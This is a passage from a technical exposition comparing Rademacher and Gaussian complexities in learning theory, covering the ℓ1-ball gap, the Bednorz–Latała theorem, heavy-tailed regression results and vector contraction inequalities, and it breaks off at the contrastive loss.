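| ℓ1 ball: magnitudes sum to at most 1 | Largest noise magnitude | 1 | about √(2 ln n) | 4.0 |

*Lecture 3* (Balakrishnan and Waudby-Smith, 2020) derives the Gaussian values for the two balls. In the second row, G is the mean length of a normal vector, which is at most √n by Jensen's inequality. In the third row, √(2 ln n) is the leading term for large n. At n = 10,000 it equals 4.3, slightly above the true value.

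Every random sign has magnitude 1, so the ratios depend on the magnitudes of the normal variables. In the cube, the best vector matches the sign of the noise at every point at full strength, so the ratio is the average magnitude of a normal variable, 0.80. In the Euclidean ball, the best vector is proportional to the noise, so the ratio is the root mean square, 1. In the ℓ1 ball, the best vector puts all its weight on the variable with the largest magnitude, so the ratio is that magnitude, about 4.0 among 10,000 variables.

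The ratio for the ℓ1 ball equals the mean of the largest magnitude, so no smaller factor can replace that mean in the inequality, and the logarithm cannot be removed in general. The ratios for the other two shapes have no logarithm. For the cube, Gaussian complexity is about 20% smaller than Rademacher complexity, but the constant √(π/2) cancels this advantage in the bound.

### Bumps on single training points

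A class of feature maps can have the ℓ1 ball as its output set. Suppose that no two training inputs are closer than 2ρ, and define a bump centred at c by

$$b_c(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \|x-c\|/\rho\bigr).$$

The bump has height 1 at its centre and falls to zero at distance ρ. Let H contain every weighted sum of such bumps, h(x) = Σ_j w_j b_{c_j}(x), with centres anywhere and Σ_j|w_j| ≤ 1. The training inputs are at least 2ρ apart, so no bump can be positive at two of them. A bump centred on the i-th input has output 1 there and 0 at every other training input. The vectors of outputs that functions in H produce on the training inputs therefore form exactly the unit ℓ1 ball.

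Allowing sums instead of single bumps does not raise the complexity, because a weighted average of vectors cannot match a given noise vector better than the best of them does. Bartlett and Mendelson use this fact to show that replacing a class with all weighted averages of its members leaves both complexities unchanged. So it is enough to consider one bump of height 1 or −1 on one training point.

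With random signs, a bump of the matching sign scores exactly 1 wherever it is placed, so moving it gains nothing. With normal variables, the best bump sits on the draw with the largest magnitude, and among 10,000 draws, four or five typically exceed 3.5 in magnitude. A single large value can therefore raise G, which cannot happen with signs because they all have magnitude 1. The difference is bigger for noise with heavier tails. With symmetric exponential variables of mean magnitude 1, the best bump would score about 9.8.

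For r coordinates, the ratio depends on how the class limits the weights. If each coordinate has its own limit of 1, both complexities are r times as large and the ratio stays at 4.0. If all coordinates share a single limit of 1, the output set is the ℓ1 ball in rn dimensions. R is still 1, but G is the expected largest magnitude among rn standard Gaussians, about 5.3 for n = 10,000 and r = 512.

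The gap shrinks quickly as the bumps widen. We can divide the 10,000 inputs into clusters of m points and replace the bumps with features that are 1 on a single cluster and 0 elsewhere. R is then the expected value of the largest absolute sum of signs over a cluster, and G is the same quantity with normal variables instead of signs.

| Points per cluster | R | G | G/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
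| 4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 1.1 |

Bednorz, Martynek and Meller (2026) give the general pattern in *Dudley-type bound for stationary Bernoulli processes*, an AI-generated note based on their unpublished work. For M clusters of m points, G is of order √(m ln M), while R is of order m or √(m ln M), whichever is smaller. R has the extra limit because a sum of m signs cannot exceed m, which matters only when m is below about ln M. A learned representation can therefore have a large gap of this type only if it has features that each respond to just a handful of training examples. Features that respond to dozens of examples at equal strength behave almost the same under signs as under normal variables.

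### The same shape in another position

Rotating the output set can change its Rademacher complexity but not its Gaussian complexity, because a standard Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in every direction. *Optimal non-gaussian Dvoretzky-Milman embeddings* (2023) illustrates this with a matrix of random signs multiplied by a vector x of length 1. If x lies along a coordinate axis, every entry of the product is ±1, so the largest magnitude is 1. If x is spread evenly over its coordinates, each entry is a sum of many small random terms and is close to Gaussian, so the largest of n entries is of order √(ln n).

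Rotating the ℓ1 ball has the same effect. Replacing the n bumps with n orthogonal waves, each with output +1/√n or −1/√n at every training point, gives an exact rotated copy of the old output set, so G is still 4.0 at n = 10,000. But R rises from 1 to order √(ln n), because each wave's inner product with the random signs is a sum of 10,000 signs with small coefficients, which is nearly normal by the central limit theorem.

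A lower bound due to Michel Talagrand, which Bednorz and Latała quote, states when this happens. Suppose an output set contains m vectors at distance at least a from one another, and none of these vectors has a coordinate larger than b in magnitude. Then, for some universal constant c,

$$R \;\ge\; c\,\min\bigl\{a\sqrt{\ln m},\; a^2/b\bigr\}.$$

For normal variables, the bound is of order a√(ln m) whatever the coordinates are. Both examples have n vectors at distance √2. The bumps have b = 1, so the second term is 2 and the bound has no logarithm. The waves have b = 1/√n, so the second term is 2√n, or 200, and the first term sets the bound. The distances between outputs therefore determine the size of G, but the size of R also depends on whether those distances come from many small differences or a few large ones.

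### The Bednorz–Latała theorem

Bednorz and Latała proved that this distinction accounts for the whole difference between the two complexities. Their theorem, published in 2014, settled a conjecture of Talagrand's that had been open for about 25 years. Consider all ways of writing every vector t of an output set T as a sum u + v, with u from a set T_1 and v from a set T_2. Define the cost of the best split as

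$$C(T) = \inf_{T \subset T_1 + T_2}\Bigl\{\,\sup_{u\in T_1}\sum_{i=1}^n |u_i| \;+\; G(T_2)\Bigr\}.$$

The theorem states that R(T) equals C(T) up to universal constant factors.

One direction has a short proof. For any signs s_i, Σs_i u_i is at most Σ|u_i|, so T_1 contributes at most its largest ℓ1 norm to R(T). T_2 contributes R(T_2), which is at most √(π/2)·G(T_2). Hence R(T) ≤ √(π/2)·C(T) for every split.

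The hard part is proving that some split gives a bound of at most a constant times R(T). For normal variables, an earlier theorem of Talagrand determines G up to a constant by dividing the output set into ever smaller pieces and adding up the contributions of successive scales, a method called chaining. For signs, Talagrand's lower bound gives the required √(ln m) only if the coordinates are small. He therefore chopped each term s_i t_i into several smaller terms, each with its own random sign. By contraction, this cannot raise the complexity, but it can bring outputs that started far apart close together. Bednorz and Latała handled this by also dropping some of the signs at certain stages, which again cannot raise the complexity. They then showed that pieces of the output set that look small after chopping either were small before or lose a definite amount of complexity when those signs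 are dropped.

They interpret chaining as explaining the part of the complexity that depends on cancellation between positive and negative terms. The ℓ1 part involves no cancellation, since it bounds the sum as if every random sign matched the sign of its coefficient.

The cube, the Euclidean ball and the ℓ1 ball are all closed under changing the sign of any one coordinate. For such a set, R is exactly the largest ℓ1 norm, because the signs of a vector with that norm can be changed to match any sign pattern. Putting the whole set into T_1 therefore gives the correct value of R, which is n for the cube, √n for the Euclidean ball and 1 for the ℓ1 ball. Putting it into T_2 instead bounds R by √(π/2)·G, which is n for the cube, about 1.25√n for the Euclidean ball and about 5.0 for the ℓ1 ball at n = 10,000. Either choice works up to a constant for the cube and the Euclidean ball. For the ℓ1 ball,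 only T_1 gives the right size, and the error from using the Gaussian bound is the logarithmic gap.

Each wave, by contrast, has an ℓ1 norm of 100, so the first part would overstate R by a factor of more than 20, while the Gaussian part gives 5.0.

Some classes need both parts. Suppose a predictor adds a linear function of 512 fixed features to a sum of bumps with total weight 20. If the features are orthonormal on the 10,000 training points and the vector of linear weights has length at most 1, the linear functions contribute at most √512, or 22.6, to either complexity. The bumps contribute 20 to R and about 80 to G. R is therefore at most 42.6 and G is about 103. Almost all of the difference comes from the bumps.

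The theorem does not show how to find a good split. Bednorz and Latała point out that the split is neither unique nor canonical, and they give no value for their universal constant. They also derive a description that is easier to interpret. Up to constants, R(T) is the smallest number B for which there is a sequence of vectors t¹, t², … such that every difference between two members of T is a limit of weighted averages of the sequence and, for each k, the sum Σs_i t^k_i has a moment of order ln(k + 2) bounded by B. A simple union bound over the right list of vectors therefore gives the correct size of any sign process.

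For a special type of output set there is an explicit formula. Bednorz and colleagues consider finite sets in which a group of permutations of the sample points carries any one vector into any other. The vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere form such a set, and so do the clusters above. Fix one vector a in the set T and define

$$Z(\tau) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{b\in T}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\bigl\{|a_i-b_i|^2/\tau^2,\;1\bigr\}\Bigr).$$

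The choice of a makes no difference, and R(T) equals the integral of −ln Z(τ) over all τ > 0, up to a constant. The formula differs from its Gaussian counterpart only in capping each squared difference at 1. For positive bumps of height 1, any two vectors differ at two points, so the inner sum is at most 2 and the integral stays below 4 for every n. Without the cap, the sum grows without limit as τ shrinks, and the integral is of order √(ln n). For these bumps, R is exactly 1 − 2^{1−n}, because the largest of the n signs is 1 unless all of them are negative.

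### What "tighter by a logarithmic factor" means

Papers sometimes describe a Rademacher bound as tighter than a Gaussian one by a logarithmic factor, which is the worst case over output sets. Replacing R̂ with √(π/2)·Ĝ in a theorem enlarges the complexity term by a factor of at most order √(ln n), and some classes reach that order. For a particular class the ratio may be 1, in which case the replacement doesn't change the bound. The logarithmic factor alone can't rank two published theorems that use different noise, since they may also differ in their norms, constants and assumptions.

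Much of the gap also disappears when the outputs are bounded. Suppose every f has values between −1 and 1, and cut each normal magnitude off at some level K. The part below K contributes at most K·R̂, by the same argument as before. The part above K contributes at most its own mean, because the outputs cannot magnify it. The best choice is the K that a normal variable exceeds in magnitude with probability R̂, and the sum of the two contributions is then

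$$\hat{G}_S(F) \;\le\; \sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-K^2/2}.$$

This bound does not depend on the sample size n. For R̂ = 0.05, K is 1.96 and Ĝ is at most 0.117, so the ratio Ĝ/R̂ is at most 2.3. For R̂ = 0.01 it is at most 2.9. The full ratio of 4.0 at n = 10,000 requires a Rademacher complexity near 1/n, as the bumps have. The ratio hardly matters in that case, because the complexity term in the generalisation bound is 0.0002 with signs and 0.0010 with normal variables, while the confidence term at the 95% level is 0.012.

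The choice of noise has a visible effect if the bumps may have a total weight of 500. Then R̂ = 0.05 but Ĝ is about 0.20, because a single bump of height 500 can be placed at the sample point with the most extreme normal variable. For the ramp loss with margin 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.112 with signs and about 0.52 with normal variables. But the ramp loss is constant for outputs above 1 and for outputs below −1, so we can clip the outputs to that range before measuring the complexity. Clipping leaves R̂ at 0.05 but lowers Ĝ to 0.117 and the Gaussian bound to about 0.31, which removes more than half of the original difference between the two bounds.

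In some problems the normal variables are part of the data, so we can't replace them with random signs. Kur and Bizeul recall that when the measurement errors in a regression are normal, and under suitable assumptions, the expected squared error of least squares within a class is at most a constant times the Gaussian complexity. A class of bumps can then fit the largest measurement error, so the logarithm describes a real effect of the noise on the fitted function.

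Using signs does not remove every logarithm either. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, study linear predictors on d features whose weights have an ℓ1 norm of at most W. If every feature has values of ±1, their upper bound is

$$\hat{R}_S \;\le\; W\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

This logarithm depends on the number of features, not the number of sample points, and Awasthi and colleagues show that every bound of this form needs it. Their extreme case has d = 2^n features, one for each pattern of signs on the sample. Some feature then matches any random signs perfectly, so R̂ equals W, and the upper bound is only about 1.18 times as large. They consider so many features unrealistic for most applications, but the n orthogonal waves, with their outputs scaled up to ±1, already produce a logarithm with d = n. In this case the Rademacher complexity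 itself contains the factor √(ln n), and using normal variables instead of random signs would give a value of the same order.

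## The limiting Gaussian process, a different comparison

Gaussian complexity puts normal weights on the points of an actual sample. The limiting Gaussian process involves no sample at all. For a class F of functions with mean zero, it consists of one normal variable W_f for each function f. These variables are jointly normal with mean zero, and the covariance of W_f and W_h is the population average E[f(x)h(x)]. The name comes from the central limit theorem: for any finite list of functions in F, the joint distribution of the sums (1/√n)Σf(x_i) approaches that of the variables W_f as n grows. On the same scale as the two complexities, the size of the process is

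$$\Gamma_n(F) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F} W_f.$$

Γ_n(F) is a different quantity from the Gaussian complexity, which is always at least 0.80 times the Rademacher complexity. For some classes, Γ_n(F) is far smaller than the Rademacher complexity, without contradicting that bound.

### Sample covariances and population covariances

On a fixed sample, the weighted sums (1/√n)Σg_i f(x_i) are also jointly normal, with the sample averages (1/n)Σf(x_i)h(x_i) as their covariances. Gaussian complexity and Γ_n therefore measure Gaussian processes that differ only in their covariances.

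For any two functions, the law of large numbers brings the sample covariance close to the population covariance. But a rich class may still contain a function whose sample variance is far too large, and the supremum can fall on that function. *Comparison and anti-concentration bounds for maxima of Gaussian random vectors* (2013) bounds the distance between the distributions of two Gaussian maxima over p variables. The bound depends on the largest difference between corresponding covariances, and on p only through log p. Statisticians use this closeness when they do not know the population covariances. In the method of *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012), they multiply the observed vectors by normal weights and use the result to estimate the distribution of a maximum.

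For infinite classes, the quality of the approximation depends on the envelope, the largest value |f(x)| that any f in the class takes at x. *Empirical and multiplier bootstraps for suprema of empirical processes of increasing complexity* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2015) compares the normal-weighted process, centred at the sample means, with the limiting one. It considers classes whose covering numbers grow polynomially as the radius shrinks. If the envelope has four finite moments and the class stays fixed as n grows, the error bound falls like n^(−1/4), up to logarithms. *Gaussian approximation of suprema of empirical processes* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) covers the unweighted sums. Its error bound contains the largest envelope value in the sample divided by √n, so a class with rare but very large outputs may approach its limit slowly.

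Γ_n can also be larger than the Rademacher complexity. With 10³⁰ independent features that take values ±1 and n = 50, Γ_n is about 1.6, whereas the Rademacher complexity cannot exceed 1.

### Can the limiting process govern the error?

Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, study regression with the squared loss. (Bartl and Bartlett, Mendelson's co-author on the 2002 paper, are different people.) Let f* be the function in F with the lowest expected loss, and let σ² be that loss. The goal is to learn a function whose expected loss exceeds σ² by at most ε, which bounds the excess loss rather than the generalisation gap.

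When the data have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the sharpest known bounds on the number of examples use the limiting process. For heavier tails, the best earlier bounds used Rademacher complexities. Both kinds of bound are localised, which means that they measure only differences between functions that are close to each other. Write ‖f − h‖ for the root mean square of f(x) − h(x) over the population. The limiting version is the smallest r for which

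$$\Gamma_n\bigl(\{f-h:\ \|f-h\|\le r\}\bigr) \;\le\; \kappa\, r\,\min\{1,\,r/\sigma\},$$

where κ is a small constant. Call this value r*. Bartl and Mendelson ask whether r* can also govern the error when the data have heavy tails.

The answer is yes, under three assumptions. The class must be convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its members. Fourth moments must be comparable to second moments, meaning that for some constant L, the fourth root of E(f − h)⁴ is at most L‖f − h‖ for all f and h in the class, and the same holds for the errors f(x) − y. This still allows distributions with no finite moment above the fourth. The learner must also have a distance oracle, a known function d(f, h) that approximates ‖f − h‖ to within a constant factor η. For linear functions, a rough approximation to the covariance matrix of the inputs is enough.

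The theorem then gives a procedure that returns a function within distance r of f* and with excess loss at most r². This guarantee holds for any r above a constant times r* and a second quantity, based on covering numbers, that usually adds at most a logarithmic factor to the number of examples. The procedure fails with probability at most 2exp(−cn·min{1, r²/σ²}). The constants depend only on L and η, so two regression problems with the same covariances have the same upper bound on the number of examples, even if one has normal data and the other has heavy tails.

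Bartl and Mendelson give no numerical values for the constants, so we can't use the theorem to certify an error for a particular sample size. They also leave open whether the bound is the best possible. The known lower bounds, which use local covering numbers, match it up to modest factors for many natural classes but differ from it substantially for some others.

### A tournament in place of the lowest training loss

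Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the sample, and a single extreme example can distort an average. For a random variable with standard deviation τ, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the average of n draws is within τ/√(δn) of the mean with probability 1 − δ. The median of means splits the sample into buckets, averages within each and takes the median of those averages. With a suitable number of buckets, its error is at most a constant times τ√(ln(2/δ)/n) with the same probability, which is the same order as for normal data. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the factor 1/√δ is 1,000, while √(ln(2/δ)) is 3.8. The difference matters because a guarantee for a huge class of functions needs a tiny failure probability for each one.

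The learner cannot apply a separate estimator to each of infinitely many functions, so Bartl and Mendelson combine the median of means with chaining. Before looking at the data, the learner uses the distance oracle to build finite approximations to the class, with at most 2^(2^s) functions at stage s. Each function is then a coarse approximation plus a series of corrections. The learner estimates the mean of each correction robustly, with a failure probability small enough for a union bound over all corrections at that stage, and adds the estimates. By Talagrand's theorem on Gaussian processes, the total error is of the order of the limiting process.

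The procedure uses these estimates in a tournament:

1. On half of the sample, it makes a crude estimate of every function's expected loss and discards functions whose loss is far too high. With high probability f* survives.
2. On the other half, it estimates the difference in expected loss for every remaining pair f and h, with an error of at most half the larger of r² and ‖f − h‖².
3. A function h beats f if the estimated loss of f is at least that of h, with a small allowance when d(f, h) is small. The procedure returns any function that beats all its rivals.

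In a convex class, the expected loss of f exceeds that of f* by at least ‖f − f*‖², which is more than the estimation error when the two functions are far apart. So f* wins all its matches, which guarantees that there is a winner. Any other winner must also have beaten f*, which is possible only if it lies close to f*.

*Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2025), a companion paper, applies the same mechanism to estimating means and shows that heavy tails can arise even from normal inputs. For example, given 10,000 standard normal vectors in 10,000 dimensions, we might estimate the mean of (w·x)⁴ for every unit vector w. The true mean is always 3. But if w points along the first sample vector, x_1, then w·x_1 is about 100, and that one example adds about 100⁴/10,000 = 10,000 to the sample average. The robust estimator keeps the error below a constant for all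 w at once, and the constant stays the same as the dimension and the sample size grow together.

### Rare large values and the ℓ1 ball

The difference between R_n and Γ_n is clearest for linear functions w·x with heavy-tailed features x and weights satisfying Σ|w_j| ≤ 1. The ℓ1 ball here is the set of allowed weights, whereas in the ℓ1 example with bumps it was the set of outputs.

Bartl and Mendelson give each of d independent features the value ±1 almost always and a value of about ±d^(1/4) with probability of order 1/d. For example, with d = 10⁸, a feature could equal ±100 with probability 10⁻⁸. The fourth moment is then about 2, so the moment assumption holds. The rare values add only 0.0001 to each feature's variance, so the population covariance matrix is still almost exactly the identity.

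A calculation for this case gives the following approximate values, with both sample-based complexities averaged over samples.

| Examples n | Limiting process Γ_n | Rademacher complexity | Gaussian complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A given feature almost never has a large value in 50 examples, but with 10⁸ features there are about 50 large values in the data. A feature with one of these values has a sample mean square of about 201 instead of 1. The class can put all its weight on that feature, and with random signs the single large value contributes 100/50 = 2 to the match. The other examples raise the best match to 2.3. The limiting process is unaffected because it uses the population variance of 1. By n = 10,000, a single large value contributes only 0.01, and the three quantities nearly agree.

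Bartl and Mendelson prove how the gap grows with d. For a fixed target error ε, the limiting process gives a sufficient sample size of order max{1, σ²}·log d, while a bound based on Rademacher complexity can't give a sample size below order d^(1/4). When d rises from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶, ln d doubles from 18 to 37, while d^(1/4) rises from 100 to 10,000. The example proves that the Rademacher bound is loose, but it doesn't prove that ordinary least squares would need d^(1/4) examples.

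An easier problem with the same geometry shows how a robust method avoids the large values. In *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under $\ell_p$ Norms*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) estimate the mean of a random vector and measure the error in its worst coordinate, which is the supremum of w·(estimate − mean) over w in the ℓ1 ball. They apply the median of means to each coordinate separately. For 10⁸ coordinates, their rule uses 19 buckets, which hold two or three examples each when n = 50. One large value corrupts only one of the 19 buckets, so the median hardly moves.

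Aden-Ali and colleagues assume only that the covariance matrix is the identity, and show that this estimator has an error of order √(ln d/n), the rate for normal data, once n exceeds about ln d. With fewer examples, no estimator can achieve that rate for every such distribution. For n = 4 and d = 10⁸, the best possible error is of order d^(1/4) = 100, whereas the formula for normal data gives about 2. Robustness alone does not guarantee the normal rate either, since a general-purpose version of the median of means, which looks for a point that agrees with the bucket medians in every direction, can have an error of order √d/n for some distributions when n is below a constant times √d.

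### Signs and normal weights on the same sample

The example is consistent with the inequality R̂ ≤ √(π/2)·Ĝ, which holds on every sample and also after averaging over samples, as in the definitions of Kur and Bizeul. In the first row of the table, Gaussian complexity is about twice the Rademacher complexity, for the same reason as in the bump example. Since Gaussian complexity is always at least about 0.80 times Rademacher complexity, it must be far above Γ_n whenever Rademacher complexity is. Bartl and Mendelson's result therefore gives no reason to replace random signs with normal weights in a generalisation bound. Their improvement comes from using population covariances and a learning procedure that tolerates rare large values.

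When losses lie between 0 and 1, one extreme input has little effect on either the Rademacher complexity or the training loss. Many network bounds lose this protection when they use contraction to pass from the losses to the outputs, which may be very large on a few inputs.

### Use with neural networks

The procedure is not practical for neural networks, and Bartl and Mendelson themselves describe it as "not intuitive, nor is it feasible from a computational perspective". The number of functions in the finite approximations can be exponential in n, and the tournament compares all surviving pairs.

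Networks also do not generally meet the theorem's assumptions. The functions that a fixed-width network can compute do not form a convex class, because the average of two such networks usually needs a network twice as wide. Two-layer networks of unlimited width with a limit on their total output weight do form a convex class, but the learner would still need the distance oracle and the finite approximations. The theorem also covers only the squared loss, and most classifiers are trained with other losses.

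In the companion paper, Bartl and Mendelson separate the geometric task of building the approximations from the statistical task of estimating means. Good approximations are available for many important classes, and slightly worse ones are much easier to build and reduce accuracy only slightly. It is still an open question whether a learner needs the distance oracle.

Work on deep networks with heavy-tailed data has used a more conventional approach. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the usual method of minimising average training loss, but with losses that are less sensitive to extreme errors, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

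## Contraction for many-coordinate representations, and contrastive learning

Scalar contraction removes the loss from a complexity bound when the loss takes one number per training example, but a representation has r coordinates. We assume for now that the predictor is fixed (a learned one also needs a chain rule), and write φ_i(u) for the loss on the i-th example when its representation vector is u. We also assume that each φ_i is L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. We want to bound the complexity of the class φ∘H of losses φ_i(h(x_i)), with h in H, by the vector-valued complexity of H.

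The scalar proof fails for r-dimensional outputs at the step where it replaces a difference of two losses with the distance between two outputs. With one coordinate, that distance is the larger output minus the smaller, so it splits into a part that depends on h and a part that depends on h′. The Euclidean distance between r-dimensional outputs doesn't split this way.

### Comparing two Gaussian processes

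Normal variables avoid the difficulty. A theorem of Vladimir Sudakov and Xavier Fernique, closely related to Slepian's lemma, compares two families of jointly normal variables with mean zero. If

$$\mathbb{E}\,(X_h-X_{h'})^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,(Y_h-Y_{h'})^2 \quad\text{for all } h,h'\in H,$$

then the mean of sup X_h is at most the mean of sup Y_h. The theorem needs only the distances between pairs, and a Lipschitz condition controls exactly those. Writing h_j for the j-th coordinate of h, take

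$$X_h=\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\varphi_i(h(x_i)),\qquad Y_h=L\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^r g_{ij}\,h_j(x_i).$$

The mean square of X_h − X_h′ is the sum of the squared differences φ_i(h(x_i)) − φ_i(h′(x_i)). By the Lipschitz condition this is at most L²Σ‖h(x_i) − h′(x_i)‖², which is the mean square of Y_h − Y_h′. Hence

$$\hat G_S(\varphi\circ H)\;\le\; L\,\hat G_S(H).$$

The same calculation works when φ_i returns a vector, with a separate normal variable for each output coordinate. This is useful for networks because a hidden layer maps one vector to another.

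For random signs, no inequality of this kind holds with a constant independent of r, because a rotation preserves distances but can raise the Rademacher complexity, as it does for the ℓ1 ball. Let r = 512, and let H be the set of all maps that send each training input to a coordinate vector or its negative. Rotating the vectors by an orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/√512 raises the vector-valued Rademacher complexity from 1 to about 3, while the Gaussian complexity stays at about 3.2. This is a reason to use normal variables when following a representation through several layers, even though Ĝ may exceed R̂ by a logarithmic factor.

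### The absolute value in Bartlett and Mendelson's proof

Bartlett and Mendelson used this route in 2002 for functions with several outputs. Their proof has a gap, because their complexity includes an absolute value and the comparison theorem does not. The distances between members of a class are not enough to bound the absolute value. For example, a class containing only the constant loss 1 has no distances to compare, but the mean of |Σg_i|/n is about 0.8/√n.

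Their theorem assumes that the loss is zero at the zero vector, which excludes this example and also allows a repair. We can add the zero function to H. Its loss is zero on every example, so sup X_h and sup(−X_h) are both at least zero, and the largest |X_h| is at most their sum. The two suprema have the same mean by symmetry, so the complexity with the absolute value is at most twice the complexity without it. The comparison theorem applies to the complexity without the absolute value. This gives 2L, the constant in their statement, so their theorem still holds.

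### Maurer's inequality for random signs

For losses that return a single number, Maurer showed that random signs work too:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\varphi_i(h(x_i))\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\;\mathbb{E}_s\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^r s_{ij}\,h_j(x_i).$$

The left side has one sign for each training point, and the right side has one for each point and coordinate.

The proof removes the functions φ_i one at a time, as in the scalar case. Averaging over s_1 leaves half the supremum, over h and h′, of A(h) + A(h′) + φ_1(h(x_1)) − φ_1(h′(x_1)). The difference of losses is at most L‖v‖, where v = h(x_1) − h′(x_1). Khintchine's inequality then turns the length back into random signs:

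$$\|v\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl|\sum_{j=1}^r s_j v_j\Bigr|.$$

Taking the mean outside the supremum can only increase the expression. For fixed signs, we can drop the absolute value by swapping h and h′, as in the scalar proof. The supremum then splits into one over h and one over h′, which have equal means. This replaces s_1φ_1(h(x_1)) with √2·L·Σ_j s_1j h_j(x_1), and repeating the step removes the other φ_i.

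The constant in Khintchine's inequality cannot be smaller than √2. For example, v = (1, 1) has length √2, while |s_1 + s_2| is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.

Maurer's argument also works for other independent symmetric variables with tails no heavier than normal ones. For normal variables, the mean of |Σg_j v_j| is exactly √(2/π)·‖v‖, so the constant becomes √(π/2), or about 1.25. Replacing the signs on the losses with normal variables and then applying the Gaussian comparison gives the same bound. The table compares the two bounds on the complexity of the losses for L = 1, in units of R̂_S(H), for three output sets in rn dimensions. The last row uses n = 10,000 and r = 512.

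| Output set of H | Bound with signs, √2·R̂ | Bound with normal variables, √(π/2)·Ĝ |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean ball | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| ℓ1 ball | 1.41 | 6.6 |

When outputs are vectors, replacing random signs with normal variables can tighten the bound by up to 29%, because the contraction inequality for signs has a larger constant than the one for normal variables. This improvement is impossible with scalar outputs. Even for vectors, the replacement can loosen the bound by much more than it can tighten it.

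*A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities using $p$-stable variables* (2019) extends the proof to losses that are Lipschitz in other norms. It uses variables Y_j for which Σv_jY_j has the same distribution as ‖v‖_p·Y_1, where ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of Σ|v_j|^p. Normal variables have this property for p = 2. For p below 2 the variables have infinite variance, so a few extreme draws can dominate the best match even more than with normal variables.

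Maurer's version remains a standard tool. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) uses it several times, in a form adapted to complexities with absolute values.

### Why one sign per point is not enough

A simpler inequality would keep one sign for each training point and bound the complexity of the losses by a constant times

$$L\;\mathbb{E}_s\sup_{h\in H}\Bigl\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(x_i)\Bigr\|.$$

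This would be convenient for linear maps, but Maurer proved that no universal constant makes it true. To see why, let r = n. For each subset A of the training points, let H contain a map that sends x_i to the i-th coordinate vector if x_i is in A and to zero otherwise. The loss is the length ‖u‖, which has Lipschitz constant 1.

The losses are then 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The best A consists of the points with positive signs, so the complexity of the losses is ½. But Σs_i h(x_i) has at most n nonzero entries, each ±1, so its length is at most √n. For n = 10,000, the proposed bound is at most 0.01 times the constant, while Maurer's inequality gives 0.71. The separate signs are necessary because the losses depend on the lengths of the vectors, and vectors in different directions can have a short sum even when each is long.

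### Losses that depend on the largest change

Some losses satisfy a stronger condition than the Euclidean one: they change by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. An example is the smallest of r numbers. For such losses, Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, proved that

$$\hat R_S(\varphi\circ H)\;\le\; C\,L\,\sqrt r\;R^*\,\ln^{3/2+\delta}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{R^*}\right).$$

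Here β bounds the outputs and the losses, δ is any positive number, and the constant C depends on δ. R* is the largest empirical Rademacher complexity that any one coordinate of H can have on any n points.

If all coordinates vary freely and have similar complexity, Maurer's bound grows in proportion to r, so a bound that grows as √r is a large improvement. In K-means clustering, the coordinates are the squared distances to r centres, and the loss is the smallest of them. Maurer's inequality gives an error bound of order r/√n, whereas Foster and Rakhlin's result gives the optimal √(r/n), up to logarithmic factors.

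Foster and Rakhlin's proof approximates each coordinate class by a finite list of output vectors, accurate to within ε at every sample point. If each list has N members, the N^r combinations approximate the whole representation, and each loss is off by at most Lε. The logarithm of the number of combinations is r·ln N, and chaining takes its square root, which produces the factor √r. The proof then returns from covering numbers to Rademacher complexity through the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. This conversion adds logarithmic factors and requires a worst-case complexity.

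The logarithms can cancel the improvement. For r = 512, β = 1 and R* = 0.01, ignoring δ, the new factor is about 224C, compared with 724 for Maurer's bound when every coordinate has complexity R*. The new bound is then smaller only if C is below 3.2, and Foster and Rakhlin give no value for C. For large enough r, the new bound is smaller whatever the value of C.

The empirical complexity also cannot replace R*. Foster and Rakhlin divide the sample into r equal groups and let coordinate j be +1 or −1 on group j and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the largest coordinate, which is 1 on the groups with a positive value and 0 on the others. The loss can therefore be 0 or 1 on each group independently of the others, which makes the complexity of the losses r/2 times that of a single coordinate. Each coordinate has low empirical complexity because it is nonzero on only n/r of the points. On a sample with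 all n points in one group, its complexity would be √r times as large.

Foster and Rakhlin also treat losses that are Lipschitz in the p-norm. If the coordinates have equal worst-case complexity, the factor is r^(1/2+1/p), up to logarithms. This falls from r at p = 2 towards √r as p grows.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains a representation without class labels. It makes the representations of similar inputs align and those of unrelated inputs differ. Each training item is a tuple containing an input x, a similar input x⁺ and k "negative" inputs x⁻_1, …, x⁻_k. The logistic version of the loss is

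$$\ell(v)=\ln\Bigl(1+\sum_{m=1}^k e^{-v_m}\Bigr),\qquad v_m=h(x)\cdot\bigl(h(x^+)-h(x^-_m)\bigr).$$

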